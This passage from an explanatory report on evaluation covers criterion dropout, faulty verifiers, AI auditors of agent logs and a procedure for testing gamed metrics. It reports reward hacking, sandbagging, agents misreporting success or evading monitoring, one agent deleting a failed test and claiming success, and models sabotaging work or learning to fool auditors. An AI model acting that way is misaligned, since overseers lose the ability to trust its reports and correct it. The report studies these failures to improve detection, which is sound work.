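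The table gives the stronger judge's average score late in training, between steps 400 and 600:

| Model and subject | All criteria | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion parameters, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion parameters, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
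| 1.7 billion parameters, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never lowered the score in these runs, and it helped most in science. But dropping 60% of the criteria left the largest medical model 0.5 points below the version trained on all of them. The medical gains are small, and each result comes from a single run.

Dropout mainly slowed the decline. The peak score was about the same with and without it in medicine, and only slightly higher with it in science. For the largest science model, the peak without dropout was 67.5, well above the late average of 57.4 with half the criteria dropped. A team that can periodically check its model with a stronger judge would probably gain more by keeping the best version than by using dropout and training to the end.

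Dropout probably does less against padding that collects many small credits than against tricks that depend on one criterion. Suppose one answer leads its rivals by six points on a single heavily weighted criterion, and another leads by one point on each of six criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both have an average lead of three points. But the first answer's lead is always either six or zero, while the second's is between two and four about 78% of the time. Training is slower when the reward is noisy, so dropout should slow down the tricks that depend on one criterion. The researchers offer this explanation as an intuition and have not established it.

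Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria measure almost the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Block dropout, which removes similar criteria as a group, scored higher than ordinary dropout for every model size in both subjects. Neither version can make up for a missing criterion. The stronger judge was also still grading checklists, so these results don't show whether the advice suited the patient better.

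Random checks can also correct a faulty reward. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the reward program checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. Ordinary training raised the reward while the share of correct answers fell. Adding audits of only part of the training data made correct answers more common and copied hints less common at all three audit rates tested, including 25%. The task is a toy, but the result suggests that careful checks can help even when it is impractical to apply them to everything.

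### Rare failures behind a high average

An average can stay high even when a system fails at something important. Suppose two detectors for the emergency monitor each catch 95 of 100 emergencies. The first misses a few of each kind, while the second catches every fire but misses all five gas leaks. Both have 95% recall, and only a breakdown by type of emergency would show that the second detector puts people who work near gas pipes at risk.

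Testing each case only once may miss failures that come and go. Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. If it always fails on the same 3%, it will still score 97% when a question counts only if the model answers it correctly five times in a row. If it instead has an independent 3% chance of error on every attempt, it will score only about 86% (0.97⁵).

A benchmark that asks each question once gives both kinds of model the same score. Relying on a model every day is closer to the stricter test.

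Evaluators can ask each question in several wordings and report how often the model gets every version right. They can also report the lowest score for any type of case alongside the average, which would expose a detector that scores well on average but misses every gas leak.

Measuring reliability requires many more tests. If a system passes all of n independent tests, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses therefore takes about 3,000 tests with no failures. Like the all-or-nothing groups of medical criteria, a consistency score also gives no partial credit, so it may work better for reporting results than for training.

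### AI models as auditors

Agents leave behind far more text than people can read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach spent about $400,000 on AI models to analyze the records. The investigators warned that one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

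Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on agent logs that people had already labeled for misbehavior. The logs came from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. The auditors included GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of clean logs, the strongest auditors caught nearly all reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. The sandbagging cases were less realistic because, in most of them, researchers had told the model to do badly and then edited that instruction out of its reasoning.

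The news site report OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives the catch rate for reward hacking as about 98%, and adds that there were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That ratio depends heavily on how common misbehavior is. The next table shows what an auditor that catches 98% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would produce from 100,000 runs:

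| Share of runs with misbehavior | Real catches | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,600 | 4,000 | 83% |
| 2% | 1,960 | 4,900 | 29% |
| 0.2% | 196 | 4,990 | 4% |

The middle row may be close to everyday coding work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them and severely evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set.

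Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but unsuitable where someone must catch nearly every case. An evaluator who knows the auditor's error rates can correct for them:

share of bad runs = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (catch rate − false-positive rate)

In the middle row, the auditor flags 6.86% of all runs, so the estimate is (0.0686 − 0.05)/(0.98 − 0.05) = 2%, which is correct despite the false alarms. But the estimate is sensitive to the error rates. If the evaluator believes the false-positive rate is 4% when it is really 5%, the estimate is 3%. The evaluator therefore has to measure the auditor's error rates on the same kind of logs it will read.

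Auditors with a narrower question can make fewer mistakes. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a detector for correct answers that an agent reached without doing the work. One sign is an answer that matches the reference but appears in nothing the agent read or computed. To test the detector, the researchers inserted the reference answer into runs it had previously cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 runs in which nothing supported the answer, and only 2 of 45 in which the agent's code had produced it.

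Automated audits can find faults in the test as well as in the agent. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one such tool, Docent, found benchmarks with several unsolvable problems. Finding these before an evaluation starts is particularly useful, since impossible tasks were part of the reason agents attacked Hugging Face.

People still have to read some of the logs. In an experiment by Anthropic, an automated auditor working alone exposed only one of three models that sabotaged their work. A human auditor caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the system had scored as most concerning. If developers train models on an auditor's verdicts, the models can learn to fool the auditor, as they can with any other judge used in training, and its verdicts are no longer a held-out measure.

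### Narrower systems and simpler metrics

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Acemoglu (2026) argues that reinforcement learning produces cheating and flattery because it pushes models to maximize imperfect measures, such as user approval and benchmark scores. Developers also keep adjusting the same general model for one task after another, and he suspects that each new skill may distort the model's behavior elsewhere, although he says nobody can be sure. He favors simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined fields such as legal work.

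Narrow systems with simple metrics can be gamed too, and the driving cases support this. ReCogDrive, a planner tested on NAVSIM, only drives, yet it learned to wobble while its score rose. L2 error, the distance from a human driver's path, is a very simple metric, but a network without cameras did well on it. A simple metric can even make things worse if it leaves out something important. In Holmström and Milgrom's example, a contractor would neglect courtesy if the client paid a bonus for punctuality.

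Narrowing a system makes it easier to list everything that matters and makes a failure in one field less likely to affect others. The driving cases don't refute Acemoglu's suspicion about general models. Testing that suspicion would require training a specialized model and a general one on the same metric, then comparing how they behave on other tasks.

In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, the economist Gans (2026) objects to keeping AI within safe fields, arguing that such limits would slow discovery and leave experimentation to a few organizations. He would rather deal with failures after they occur, much as societies learn to manage people despite their faults. But that depends on someone noticing the failures, which is harder when a score has been gamed.

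### A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator can combine several of these methods in five steps:

1. Map the scoring chain. For each number in the score, record which part of the system it describes, any threshold it has to pass and its weight.
2. Perturb the outputs. Make changes that clearly harm the system and check that the score falls, then make harmless changes and check that it doesn't.
3. Keep at least one measure of the underlying function away from everyone who trains, tunes or selects the system.
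4. Test the assembled system, including the people who work with it.
5. Repeat the first four steps after each round of optimization.

For the hypothetical emergency monitor, the map runs from an event through the detector and the filter to the operator. It shows that management's mean score leaves out how many real alarms the filter discards and how many alarms, real or false, reach the operator. Drawing the map would have exposed the main problem before anyone retuned the system.

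Manheim recommends a similar exercise that he calls pre-gaming, in which the designers of a metric imagine how people might exploit it. Perturbation turns those ideas into measurements. The evaluator can apply three harmful changes to the original monitor:

| Change | Mean component score | Emergencies that reach the operator | False alarms that reach the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 85.5 | 10 |
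| The filter also discards half of the real alarms it used to pass | 0.90 | 42.8 | 10 |
| The detector raises ten times as many false alarms | 0.90 | 85.5 | 100 |
| Every alarm arrives ten minutes late | 0.90 | 85.5 | 10 |

The score misses all three. Counting the alarms that reach the operator reveals the first two, but not the delay. A better measure of the underlying function is the number of emergencies that reach the operator within one minute. Following Kabra and colleagues, the evaluator should also report the number of false alarms as a separate figure, because either number can change without the other.

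The held-out measure could be that count on a set of staged emergencies that neither team has seen. The set has to be large enough to distinguish a real fall from chance. With 100 emergencies per version, a fall from 85.5 to 68.6 would be clear, but a fall to 80 would not. Detecting the smaller fall reliably would take more than 700 per version, or fewer if both versions face the same emergencies. The teams can know what the evaluator counts, but not which emergencies are in the set. The set becomes less useful each time someone uses its results to choose between versions, so the evaluator should keep a second set in reserve.

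To test the assembled system, the evaluator runs the old and new modules in every combination. The table assumes that each filter setting passes and removes the same shares of alarms with either detector:

| Detector | Filter | Emergencies that reach the operator | False alarms that reach the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 85.5 | 10 |
| New | Old | 93.1 | 100 |
| Old | New | 63.0 | 1 |
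| New | New | 68.6 | 10 |

Comparing rows shows what each module contributes, much as the difference reward does for agents in the bar problem. With either filter, the new detector gets more emergencies through but adds false alarms. The new filter loses more than 20 emergencies with either detector. The best choice may be the new detector with the old filter, but only if the operator can deal with 100 false alarms without starting to ignore the real ones. The evaluator can find that out only by including operators in the test. At Uber, the safety of the whole car also depended on an operator, and nobody was checking whether the operator was paying attention.

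Suppose management then adopts the new count as the target for both teams. The detector team might stage its own practice fires with a smoke machine and tune the detector to that machine's smoke. If the evaluator's staged fires use the same kind of machine, the count will rise even if the monitor gets no better at detecting real fires. The evaluator therefore has to perturb the retuned monitor's outputs again and test it on emergencies from another source, such as recordings from a different site. If the count has risen on the staged fires but not on the new recordings, management should go back to the earlier version of the monitor until the teams know what the tuning exploited.
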